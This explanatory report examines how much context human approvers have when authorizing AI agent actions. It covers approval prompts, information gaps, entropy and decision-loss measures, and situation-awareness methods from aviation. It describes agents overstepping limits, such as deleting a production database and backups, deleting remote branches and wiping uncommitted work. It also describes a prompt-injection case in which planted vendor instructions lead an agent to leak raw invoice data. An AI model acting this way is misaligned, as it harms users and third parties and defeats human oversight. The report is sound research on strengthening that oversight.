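# Measuring how much context human approvers have when they authorize AI agent actions

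## What happens when an AI agent asks a person for approval?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with software tools. While a chatbot returns text for its user to act on, an agent edits files, runs commands, sends messages and spends money on the user's behalf, so a mistake directly affects somebody's files, inbox or bank account. A common precaution is to make the software stop and ask a person for permission before certain actions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found this kind of approval in 15.

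The approver sees a few lines on a screen. The action's consequences depend on what the agent did earlier, what the files and accounts contain, and who else relies on them, and those lines may leave out any of this. Measuring an approver's context means finding out how much of this information they knew when they decided.

### From the task to the action

An agent consists of a model, which writes text, and a harness, the software that runs the model's tool calls and determines when to request a person's approval. A tool call is a request for one action with its exact arguments, such as a specific shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) or an email to a specific address with a specific attachment. The model can only write these requests, so it cannot delete a file without the harness. In the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, the model is Claude and the harness is a program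 called Claude Code.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's task, instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a tool call or a closing message. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times before it returns control to the user.

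In the agent's loop, approval comes after the model requests an action and before the harness executes it. Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and has chosen manual mode, in which a person reviews the actions. (New sessions now usually start in a different mode, where a second model allows or blocks actions in the person's place.) The agent has changed some code and needs to run the project's tests, so the model writes a tool call containing the command `npm test`. According to Anthropic's documentation, the harness checks the command against the user's rules, starting with those that forbid actions, then those that require asking the person, then those that allow actions, and applies the first rule that matches. Many read-only commands, such as listing a folder, run without the person being asked.

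No rule allows or blocks this command, so the harness shows the developer an approval prompt. The prompt contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a line stating that it requires approval, and the options. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of this form, approve it and switch to automated review, or refuse. The harness runs an approved command and passes the output to the model, which continues working. If the developer refuses, the command does not run, and the developer can attach a comment that the model receives as the reason for the refusal.

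The option to stop further questions answers the current one and also saves a standing rule, a permission set in advance that allows, refuses or refers to the user a whole class of actions. Here the rule covers every command that starts with `npm test`, in all later sessions in the same project. The harness enforces standing rules whatever the model writes. It does not enforce plain-language instructions, such as a sentence in the project notes telling the agent to leave the database alone, which only affect what the model attempts. Wang and colleagues found written policies of some kind in 14 of the 21 products, and observe that products tend to fall back on plain-language instructions.

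When the agent stops, there are two accounts of what it did. The trace is the harness's log of the agent's steps. The self-report is the agent's own written account, such as a closing message saying that it has added the file the user wanted. Both can be accurate, but the self-report is model output and can omit a step or get one wrong. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's success verifiable only if someone can check it with evidence from outside the model's own narrative. A trace can provide that evidence, but traces are long.

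The approver also sees the agent's own wording before the action, because the description on a prompt like the one above arrives with the tool call. Unlike the human approver, the automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode does not get this description. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the engineers remove the agent's prose and its descriptions of tool calls so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

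### A command that reads the same either way

Now suppose the agent's bug fix has left the files in a mess, and the agent next asks for permission to run `git reset --hard`.

Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files. Developers periodically "commit" their work, which saves a snapshot of the files to that history. Edits made since the last commit exist only in the working files. Running `git reset --hard` with nothing after it returns the files to the last snapshot. According to Git's manual, the command discards any changes to the files Git tracks and deletes any untracked files that are in the way of restoring them. The nearest everyday equivalent is closing every document in a folder without saving.

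This command has ordinary uses. The manual gives the example of a developer who tries to combine two versions of a project, gets many conflicts, has no time to resolve them and undoes the attempt with a hard reset. An agent that has made bad edits has much the same reason to run it.

Whether to approve depends on what is in the folder. If the developer committed everything before giving the agent its task, the reset removes only the agent's failed edits. If the developer has spent the day on a different part of the project without committing, the reset removes that work too. Git records the old snapshot before resetting, so committed work is recoverable, but the uncommitted edits were never in the history. Claude Code's own undo feature would not help much either. Anthropic says it reverses a shell command's changes to a file only if the agent had already changed that file with its editing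 tools, so it would not restore a file that only the developer had worked on.

The approver sees `git reset --hard` in both cases, and could understand the command fully yet have no basis for choosing. The approver needs to know which files have uncommitted changes, and a quick `git status` lists them. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, Anthropic's Claude Code runs `git status` and shows its automated reviewer whether any such work is present.

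Even a list of changed files shows only that there is something to lose. The changes could be the developer's own work or failed edits by the agent that the developer wants gone. To tell which, the approver needs to know who made the edits and whether anyone still wants them.

*Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes such a loss. The user says several agents working in one folder overwrote each other's edits, and the clean-up, which reportedly used `git reset --hard` and similar commands, wiped the user's earlier uncommitted work.

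Commands outside Git can have the same problem. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine instruction to delete the products of an earlier build and build the program again. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. In one of the paper's two example folders it removes only the old build, but in the other it removes the source code and the project's entire history.

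An approver can also lack a necessary fact when an agent asks to send an email. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions, which lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user allowed email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Only someone who knows how the file was made can tell that sending it breaks the user's one restriction. That information is several steps back in the trace, whereas the fact missing in the Git example was about the current state of a folder.

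### Approving a plan, an action or a result

Everything so far concerns approval of a single action. A person can also approve earlier, when the agent has only a plan, or later, when the work is done.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, explores the project and writes out what it intends to do. It normally edits no source files until the user accepts the plan. A plan shows the approver the purpose and order of the work, which a single command does not. But the approver can't review most of the tool calls, because the agent hasn't generated them yet. For example, "Restore the project to a clean state and try again" is a sensible line in a plan, but the agent could carry it out with a hard reset, which can discard uncommitted work. People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual requests, according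 to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

A great advantage of reviewing a finished result is that the person can see its effects. In another Claude Code mode, the agent edits files freely and the user reviews the changes afterwards, typically in a "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the files before and after. Wu and colleagues describe a system called YoloFS, in which the agent works on a staging copy of the files and a person reviews the accumulated changes before they are applied to the real files.

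Without a staging copy, this kind of review comes too late for irreversible actions, such as an email to an auditor. The hard reset is a worse problem for reviewers because it leaves the tracked files identical to the last snapshot, so an ordinary diff against that snapshot is empty. A reviewer who relied on the diff would see no changes, even though the agent had destroyed eight hours of work.

So the approver sees different information in each of the three kinds of approval. Approving a plan is weak evidence that the person would have agreed to each command in it, and approving a command is weak evidence that they would have agreed to its effects.

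### What a recorded approval proves

Organizations often keep a log of approvals for auditors or in case something goes wrong. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers who build agents, includes sample code for one. Each entry holds the job's identifier, the decision, the approver's name, the time and, optionally, a reason. If the approver gives no reason, the code passes the word "Approved" to the waiting job as the reason. The guide also advises developers to show users exactly what an action will do, with all its arguments, but the sample log has no field for what was on the screen or how the approver understood it.

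Two developers may approve the same hard reset with very different amounts of context. One runs `git status` first and sees that there is nothing to lose, while the other clicks yes while reading something else. Their log entries differ only in the name and the time. If the second developer happens to have committed everything that morning, the reset is harmless in both cases, so neither the log nor the outcome shows whether the approver understood the request. The overall approval rate does not distinguish careful approvers from inattentive ones either. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of the commands are probably routine, so a careful reader might approve nearly as many.

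An approval prompt improves safety only if the person would refuse a wrong action. Otherwise, it only adds a delay. The person may also be unable to stop the action after approving it. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that misread a routine task, erased a rental software company's live data and all the backups, and caused a 30-hour outage. Nobody can investigate an action and stop it in nine seconds, whether or not a prompt came first, so approvers can rely only on what they know before they approve.

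An approval also shifts responsibility to the person who gives it. After a bad reset, the log shows that the developer approved it. Holding the developer responsible may be fair if the prompt mentioned forty uncommitted files. If it showed only the command, the developer is being held responsible for a fact the prompt left out. Vague consent raises the same problem. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work in Git), and the agent began deleting branches on the remote server, when the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The user asked for a clean-up, but it is much less clear that they agreed to the deletion of remote branches.

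Zhu and Cai warn that a button that lets a person take over doesn't by itself prove effective control, and the same caution applies to a button marked "Yes". They also separate the person who delegates a task from the people it affects, who may have approved nothing, such as the suppliers whose invoices go to the auditor or the customers of a company whose database disappears. They argue that these people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy. Someone who complains will want to know what information the approver had in front of them when they agreed, and a log like Cloudflare's sample doesn't show that.

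## What is the gap between what an approver sees and what an action does?

The gap consists of those of an action's consequences that the approver does not know about when the action runs. Consequences are all the changes the action causes, including side effects and effects on other people. For `git reset --hard`, they include the reverted files, the lost edits and the time someone spends rewriting those edits.

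An approver can lack a fact for four different reasons, which call for different fixes.

A display gap is information that matters but does not appear on the screen. If the prompt for a hard reset contains only the command, the developer cannot see whether the folder holds uncommitted work.

An uptake gap occurs when the approver does not read, understand or use information that is on the screen. For example, a prompt for a reset might list forty modified files. A developer on the twentieth prompt of the morning might approve it without looking at the list, or might read the list without realizing that a reset destroys those modifications.

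A timing gap arises when something changes after the harness creates the display but before the action runs. Suppose the prompt appears at 2:00 and correctly reports a clean folder. The developer keeps editing in another window, returns at 2:20 and clicks yes, and the reset erases the new edits.

An execution gap is the difference between the action as approved and what happens when it runs. For example, an approver allows one $40 payment, but the payment service responds slowly, so the tool tries again and the shop charges the card twice.

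A gap can fit more than one category. If the payment tool's manual mentions the retries, the harness could have warned about them, so the double charge is partly a display gap. A workable rule is to classify a gap by when the missing fact arose. If it arose before the prompt appeared, the problem is display or uptake. If it arose while the prompt was waiting, the problem is timing, and if it arose only as the action ran, the problem is execution.

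The gaps also interact. Persuading developers to read every prompt carefully achieves nothing if the prompt contains only the command.

### How much uncertainty a display leaves

Let X be the consequence and D the display. In the simplest case X has two values: the reset destroys somebody's work, or it doesn't. The uncertainty about X that remains once D is known is the conditional entropy:

H(X|D) = −Σ P(x, d) log₂ P(x|d)

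The sum runs over every pair of a consequence x and a display d. The result is in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A value of zero means the consequence is certain given the display.

Claude Shannon called this quantity "equivocation" in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) and used it to measure how much information a message loses to noise. He proved that it equals the extra information the receiver would need to correct the message. A better approval prompt would have to add that much information.

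How often an approver is right doesn't show how much the approver knows about the requests. Shannon illustrated the problem with a line so noisy that the symbols coming out have nothing to do with the zeros and ones going in. Half of them match by chance, yet the receiver learns nothing about what was sent. Similarly, if nine requests in ten are harmless, an approver who says yes to everything is right nine times in ten without looking at any of them.

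A person who relies on the display alone cannot learn more about X than the display shows. Suppose a clean folder and a folder holding a day's uncommitted work produce the same prompt. An approver who sees only the prompt cannot tell which folder it is, however expert they are or however long they think. If U is what the person takes from the display, then H(X|U) is at least as large as H(X|D), by the data processing inequality. Training and patience can therefore narrow an uptake gap but not a display gap.

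Approvers rarely rely on the display alone. A developer who committed everything a minute ago knows that the reset is safe, even if the prompt shows only the command. This prior knowledge, K, doesn't come through the display, so the limit above no longer applies and the right quantity is H(X|D,K). If a measurement ignores K, a prompt will score too low for omitting things the approver already knew and too high for repeating them. The display's own contribution is the drop from H(X|K) to H(X|D,K).

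Prior knowledge can also make a display more useful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value of a signal as how much it improves decisions beyond those based on what the person already knows. They show that this can be smaller or larger than the signal's value alone. In their medical example, a disease affects one person in a thousand, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases with 1% false alarms. One positive finding raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent ones raise it to 83.1%. Similarly, a list of modified files means little to a stranger, but a developer who remembers which files they edited can tell at once whether their own work is at risk.

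*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives a numerical example of this kind of split knowledge. An assistant has some code for deleting files and may ask a human before running it. Only the human knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely. A match earns 3 points on the old system and 5 on the new one, while a mismatch loses 5 points on the old system and 1 on the new one. If the assistant always asks but doesn't reveal the code's type, the human does best by approving only on the new system, which earns an average of 1 point. If the prompt included the code's type, the human could approve only the matches and would earn an average of 2 points with the same payoffs.

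In the example, the assistant does better by sometimes acting without approval than by always asking a poorly informed human. It can earn 1.75 points by running code for the old system without asking and asking only about code for the new one.

### What the uncertainty costs

Bits do not reveal how much harm the missing information does. Decision loss does: it is the expected cost of the approver's choices minus the expected cost of the choices they would make with full knowledge. If A is the approver's choice, c(A, X) its cost and a*(X) the best choice for someone who knows X, then:

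Decision loss = E[c(A, X)] − E[c(a*(X), X)]

The numbers in this hard reset example are illustrative. Suppose that uncommitted work exists 10% of the time and that losing it wastes 60 minutes. Refusing a safe reset wastes 10 minutes, because the agent has to find another way to clean up. Approving a safe reset or refusing a harmful one wastes no time, so a fully informed approver would lose no time.

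An approver who sees only the command cannot tell whether there is uncommitted work, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits. Always approving loses an average of 0.1 × 60 = 6 minutes per prompt, while always refusing loses 0.9 × 10 = 9 minutes. Approving is the better policy whenever the chance of uncommitted work is below one in seven, where the expected losses are equal. So a developer who approves every time is making the best choice given the information in the prompt, even though it may look careless.

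If the prompt also shows the file status and the developer always reads it, the loss falls to zero. If they read it half the time and approve without reading it the rest of the time, the loss is 3 minutes. H(X|D) is zero in both cases because it depends on what the display contains, not on whether anyone reads it.

| Prompt and approver (illustrative numbers) | H(X\|D), in bits | Average loss per prompt, in minutes |
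|---|---|---|
| Command only, always approve | 0.47 | 6 |
| Command only, always refuse | 0.47 | 9 |
| File status shown and always read | 0 | 0 |
| File status shown, read half the time | 0 | 3 |
| File status always read, but 2% of clean folders gain new work before the reset runs | 0.13 | 1.1 |

The last row is a timing gap, in the same units as the others. An execution gap would fit too, because X describes what happens when the action runs.

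The 3-minute figure assumes that the developer is equally likely to skip the status in safe and dangerous cases. That is probably optimistic, because people may well skip it when they are absorbed in their own work, which is also when they have uncommitted edits. If the developer skips it in 80% of the dangerous cases, the loss is 4.8 minutes, whatever the overall reading rate.

Research on charts has divided loss in this way before. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares people who use a chart with an imaginary reader who makes perfect use of it. In its worked example, someone decides each day whether to salt a parking lot, with a penalty of 10 points for salting needlessly and 100 for leaving it unsalted in a freeze. The expected low is always 5°C, and only the uncertainty of the forecast varies. A chart that shows only the expected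 low doesn't help, because even a perfect reader loses 7.96 points a day with or without it. Charts that include the uncertainty reduce that reader's loss to 5.69. Like the first chart, a prompt that shows only `git reset --hard` is accurate but looks the same in the cases that the reader needs to tell apart.

Wu, Guo and colleagues also separate two failures within the uptake gap. People may fail to distinguish displays that contain different information, or they may notice the difference but choose badly. A yes-or-no answer does not separate these well, because many beliefs lead to the same answer. In the reset example, developers who put the risk at 1% and at 14% will both approve. Asking them for the probability as well as the decision would reveal the difference.

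Another way to detect an uptake gap is to look for information that people's decisions don't yet reflect. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines a measure of how much a signal could improve the payoff beyond what the decisions already capture. If every prompt shows the file status, and combining that status with the developers' answers would still prevent many losses, then the developers are not making full use of it.

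### Why bits and minutes can disagree

A prompt can remove more uncertainty than another and still be less useful. Suppose the reset will also discard one of eight equally likely sets of failed edits by the agent, none of which anybody wants. If X includes everything that disappears, these edits add 3 bits to the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the developer's own work. A prompt that identifies only the agent's edits leaves just 0.47 bits of uncertainty, but it is useless because the average loss is still 6 minutes. A prompt that shows only whether the developer's work is at risk leaves 3 bits but reduces the average loss to zero.

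Excluding edits nobody wants from X helps, but the disagreement can persist even when X is a single yes-or-no question. Suppose one prompt marks 30% of the safe folders as certainly safe. The risk in the unmarked folders rises to 13.7%, which is still below one in seven, so the developer keeps approving everything and loses 6 minutes per prompt. Another prompt warns about one in ten of the dangerous folders and marks nothing else, which cuts the loss to 5.4 minutes. Information has decision value only if it changes somebody's choice, so the marking has none here, even though it removes more uncertainty than the warning does, leaving 0.42 bits instead of 0.44.

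Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, construct a similar case with three possible states. The signal that leaves less uncertainty gives a lower expected payoff (3/8 against 1/2), largely because it is good at identifying a state in which the choice makes no difference. Amin and colleagues describe a case in which the two measures agree. A signal's decision value equals its information in bits if the decision is a probability forecast and the penalty is "log loss", which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. There is no reason to expect the harm from a lost afternoon to follow that formula.

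Some displays can be ranked without deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be. Blackwell's theorem, which Rauh and colleagues restate, compares two sources of information about the same thing. The first is at least as good as the second, however the mistakes are weighted, if and only if the second can be produced from the first by dropping or scrambling information. A prompt with the command and the file status is therefore never worse than the command alone, since deleting a line turns the first into the second. Likewise, a full log is never worse than a summary of it.

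The theorem assumes a perfect reader with unlimited time, so it doesn't show that real approvers should see everything. For real people, Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for misusing a signal from the signal's marginal value, and the result can be negative. The misuse they study is treating two sources as independent when both rest on the same evidence. An approver could easily do this if the agent states in both its plan and its description of the command that the folder is clean. The two statements look like separate confirmations, but both may rest on a single check the agent made an hour ago.

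### Violations that appear only across several steps

Hossain and colleagues call a violation local if it is visible in the requested call and its arguments, as when an agent asks to send money to a prohibited recipient. They call it cumulative if it becomes visible only in relation to earlier steps. In the previous section's invoice example, the user allowed only summary totals but report.csv held raw rows, which is a cumulative violation. Even if the harness printed every argument of the final call, H(X|D) would not change, because the tool, recipient and file name are the same whether the file holds totals or raw rows.

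Hossain and colleagues' system records how the agent made each file. When the agent creates a file from several inputs, the system lists all of them as ancestors, even if it is unclear whether the agent copied something from each. Before a consequential action, the system compares this history with the user's restriction and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. The unknown verdict prevents approvers from taking the lack of a warning to mean that the system checked everything and found nothing wrong, which is a common mistake.

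In a test on scripted cases, the full system detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps. An approver who sees only the final call also lacks that record.

A complete chronological log would also show that the agent copied raw rows into report.csv, and so would a single sentence stating that the attachment came from raw rows. For this violation, H(X|D) is zero in both cases, so any difference in people's decisions must come from uptake, which Hossain and colleagues tested in a separate user study.

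Actions that are each permitted can break a rule in combination, even without an attacker or a hidden file. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives the example of an organization that lets an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not both for the same payment. Approving each step separately therefore doesn't amount to approving the sequence. The paper notes that the reverse also happens, since a supervisor may approve a whole workflow containing steps that would be forbidden by themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on cumulative effects as one of the two main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

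### Who decides which consequences count

Both measures depend on someone deciding what X includes and how bad each outcome is. Suppose the uncommitted edits in the reset example belong to a colleague who shares the folder. If only the approver's time counts, approving loses no time and refusing a safe reset wastes 10 minutes, so always approving has no decision loss. If the hour the colleague would lose counts as well, the loss is again 6 minutes per prompt, even though the prompt and the click are the same.

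Several parties have a claim to make this choice. Surapani and colleagues rank them in layers, from the human user or "data subject" (the person the data is about) at the top, through the organization that deploys the agent and the agents themselves, to the tools. They treat the top layer as the source of legitimate authority, though the organization can prohibit something a user requests. But a user and a data subject may want different things. In the invoice example, the user gives the instructions, but it is the suppliers' information that goes to the auditor. A single figure for decision loss doesn't show such conflicts, so anyone reporting one should state whose losses it includes.

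What somebody permitted can also differ from what they intended. Armesto and Kolb use "authorized" to mean allowed by an explicit policy, and point out that the policy may be incomplete or unjustified. An agent can stay within the rules and do something the user would have hated. It can also break the rules while doing what the user wants, for instance if the auditor asks for the raw rows and the user is happy to send them, but the company forbids it.

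Wang and colleagues describe how loose instructions can permit actions the user didn't intend. A user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions has permitted whatever an attacker may have written there. A request to "fix this bug" leaves most of the limits on the agent's actions unstated. Even a seemingly precise instruction to delete all the .tmp files in a project is safe only if the user doesn't need any of them, which depends on how that user works. A more capable model cannot infer facts that are nowhere in its input, and Wang and colleagues take this as a reason to keep people involved. The missing facts also make it harder to close the gap between what an approver sees and what an action does, because a harness can't reliably select the facts to show without information about what the user cares about.

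Permission is easier to measure because the action can be compared with a text. When Hossain and colleagues removed the check against the user's own restriction, their system detected only 30 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69, and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. General warnings about sensitive actions were a poor substitute for the user's actual words. But those words cover only what the user thought to mention. An agent told to send "summary totals only" could still send a total that reveals a confidential deal with one supplier.

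Decision loss can capture intention because it compares the person's choice with the one they would have made with full knowledge. In an experiment, the designer can determine that second choice by assigning the penalties. In ordinary use, somebody has to show the approver what the action did and ask whether they would still have approved it. The answer may be unreliable if the action has just destroyed a day's work, since few people will say they would have accepted the risk.

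## What does research on supervisory control say about people who approve machine proposals?

Pilots, power-plant operators and air traffic controllers were approving machines' proposals long before AI agents existed, and psychologists have measured how often these workers notice when the machine is wrong.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this kind of work supervisory control. A person sets goals and gives instructions, a computer handles the moment-to-moment control, and the person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed it for undersea vehicles that people operate remotely. Pilots of modern airliners work this way for most of the flight between take-off and landing.

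Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, lists Sheridan's five roles for a supervisor: planning, teaching the machine, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. A developer using a coding agent performs all five when they decide what to fix, write the task, read the output, refuse or stop an action, and word the next task differently. An approval prompt combines monitoring and intervening in one click, but the mistake may have happened earlier.

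Olson gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew meant to enter a descent angle of about three degrees, but they had missed that the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the same keystrokes set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Similarly, the effect of `git reset --hard` depends on what is in the folder.

### Waiting for a yes or waiting for a no

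In management by consent, the machine proposes an action and takes it only if the person agrees, whereas in management by exception it goes ahead unless the person stops it. The two are adjacent on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation.

Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens if nobody answers. Suppose the agent proposes a hard reset while the developer is at lunch. Under consent, the agent waits and the developer's uncommitted edits survive. Under exception with a thirty-second countdown, the agent discards the edits before the developer is back. Consent therefore protects people who are away from their desks, but it offers much less protection to people who are present and click yes to everything.

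*Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", mentions an older description of management by consent as requiring the pilot's involvement and therefore some awareness. That inference is doubtful, because a person can press a button while knowing very little about what it does.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* describes an experiment in which people and drones identified targets. Participants worked manually, with automated advice, by consenting to the drone's choices, or by vetoing them. They performed better, with less stress and a lower workload, when they gave consent or held a veto than when they worked manually or with advice. Stress was slightly higher with the veto than with consent, and one participant wanted to confirm each choice before the drone made it. Better average scores can come from good automation as well as good oversight, so these results don't show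 that either consent or a veto makes people better at catching the machine's mistakes.

As agent users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each action (management by consent) towards intervening only when needed (management by exception). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage data, in which experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt their agents more often.

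### Pilots who agreed to the wrong thing

In the most relevant experiment on consent, *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots each fly eight simulated descents. During a descent, air traffic control sends instructions called clearances, such as "descend to this altitude", and the pilot decides whether to accept each one and whether to let the aircraft's computers carry it out as they propose. Every descent contained a different conflict that a well-informed pilot would have refused or corrected. Olson and Sarter also varied the time pressure and the display design.

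*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) defines the two main types of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong. It may break another restriction on the flight or be impossible to follow, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't want.

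Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and let the automation proceed. They were worse at detecting implementation conflicts than goal conflicts, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson describes a feature of some flight computers that does more than pilots expect. When a pilot changes the landing runway, the software also deletes all the altitude restrictions the pilot entered earlier. This makes sense if the new runway means landing in the opposite direction, but not if the aircraft is only moving to a parallel runway, where air traffic control still expects the pilot to meet the restrictions. Pilots often don't check for the deletion, so they miss it.

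The way pilots monitor automation is a plausible explanation for this pattern. According to Olson, pilots in automated cockpits no longer scan all the instruments, but look at particular ones to confirm that the system is doing what they expect. These checks can reveal an omission, because the expected result is missing, but they all succeed if the computer does everything the pilot wanted and something else besides. A developer makes the same kind of check when they expect a hard reset to remove the agent's failed edits and then see that those edits are gone. This doesn't show whether the reset also removed the developer's own edits.

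Poor feedback from the machine also contributed. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. This is an uptake gap, since the pilots had the information in front of them.

*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation were both associated with poor detection. Pilots who trust the controller would understandably examine the controller's instructions less, but the result for automation is puzzling because one would expect pilots who distrust it to examine its actions more. Telling approvers to be suspicious of their agents may therefore not help much.

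The experiment can't measure how often pilots approve bad proposals in ordinary flying, because every descent contained a conflict. If anything, this made the conflicts easier to catch, since encountering them repeatedly gave the pilots a reason to look for more.

### Noticing, understanding and foreseeing

In 1995, the engineer Mica Endsley defined three levels of situation awareness, and most later researchers have used her definition. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts, level 2 is comprehending what they mean together, and level 3 is projecting what will happen next. A pilot who "didn't know" could have failed at any of these levels. The table applies them to the hard reset and the invoice email from the earlier sections.

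| Level | Approving `git reset --hard` | Approving the email to the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | Sees the command and the list of forty modified files | Sees the recipient and the attachment, report.csv |
| 2. Comprehension | Realizes that some of the modifications are their own uncommitted work | Realizes that the file contains raw invoice rows |
| 3. Projection | Foresees that the reset will destroy this work and that Git has no copy | Foresees that the auditor will receive data the user wanted to withhold |

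The gaps in the previous section explain why a person hasn't reached a given level of knowledge. The email has a display gap at level 2, because an ordinary prompt doesn't show where the file came from, so nobody could reach that level by studying the prompt. A developer who sees the forty files but doesn't connect them with the morning's work has an uptake gap at level 2.

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified the situation awareness errors in a set of incident reports. About 76% were failures of perception, 20% of comprehension and 3% of projection. This suggests that measurement should start with what people see. However, the figures probably understate failures of comprehension and projection, because people can more easily report missing an instrument than failing to make a prediction.

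Approval depends heavily on projection, because the person decides before the action happens. The approver has to know both that the folder has uncommitted work in it and what the command will do to that work.

People with better situation awareness tend to perform better, but not reliably enough for a measure of one to replace a measure of the other. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between the two. An approver can understand a request and still decide badly, or decide correctly by luck without understanding it.

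### Blanking the screen or timing the answer

Researchers have two main ways to test awareness with questions. The older one is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers first work out what someone doing the job needs to know at each of the three levels, and write questions about it. Participants then do the job in a simulator. The simulation freezes at a moment they can't predict, and the displays go blank. Participants answer some of the questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. Researchers score the answers against the simulator's record of the true situation, so feeling well informed doesn't raise a participant's score.

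A SAGAT test of an approval prompt could use a copy of a software project. The agent asks to run a hard reset, the developer reads the prompt for as long as they like, and the screen goes blank as they click. The developer then says which folder the command would have affected, whether it held uncommitted work, whose work it was, and what would have remained.

The alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed in studies of air traffic control. The simulation keeps running and the displays stay visible. The participant gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts the question when they have a moment. The delay roughly measures how busy they are. They then hear the question, and the researchers time the answer. A very quick answer suggests that the participant already had the fact in mind, a somewhat slower one that they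 knew where to look, and a long search that they knew neither the fact nor where to find it.

Suppose a developer never memorizes the list of modified files but always glances at it before approving a reset. This developer could score as unaware on SAGAT but would get credit on SPAM for finding the answer quickly. However, SAGAT can reveal a confident false belief that a person would correct before answering if the screen were in view. A slow reader can also score as uninformed on SPAM.

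With either method, researchers also need a record of what was on the screen to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a display gap or an uptake gap. Both methods can also change the behaviour they measure, since a developer who has just been asked "Is there any uncommitted work in this folder?" is likely to check before the next reset. Researchers who want to know what a developer would decide without being questioned should record the decision before asking anything.

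Critics of SAGAT argue that it measures memory more than awareness and that the freezes disrupt the task. Endsley tested both objections in 1995 with pilots in simulated air combat. The pilots could still answer questions five or six minutes after a freeze, and up to three freezes of as much as two minutes each had no measurable effect on how well they fought. The experiment was too small to rule out any effect, but its results make a large disruption unlikely.

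SPAM also causes some disruption, because the person has to answer questions while still doing the job. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared the two methods and found that SAGAT was sensitive to differences between conditions in 94% of studies and SPAM in 64%. She invented SAGAT, so the comparison calls for some caution. An outside review, *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), reaches a similar view. It covers 14 earlier reviews and 38 measurement tools, and finds little evidence of validity for most of the tools. SAGAT has the most evidence, and the review suggests it as current best practice despite concerns about how practical it is to use.

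The dispute about freezes matters less for approval prompts than for air combat. An agent waiting for approval has already stopped, so a researcher can blank the screen without interrupting its work. Approvers can see the command when they decide, so it would be odd to penalize them for not memorizing it. But if a relevant fact, such as how the agent made report.csv, appeared forty steps earlier and the prompt doesn't repeat it, the approver has to remember it or look for it. SAGAT suits facts like these, while SPAM is a better fit when the approver can find the fact with one click.

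### Why a reliable machine is hard to check

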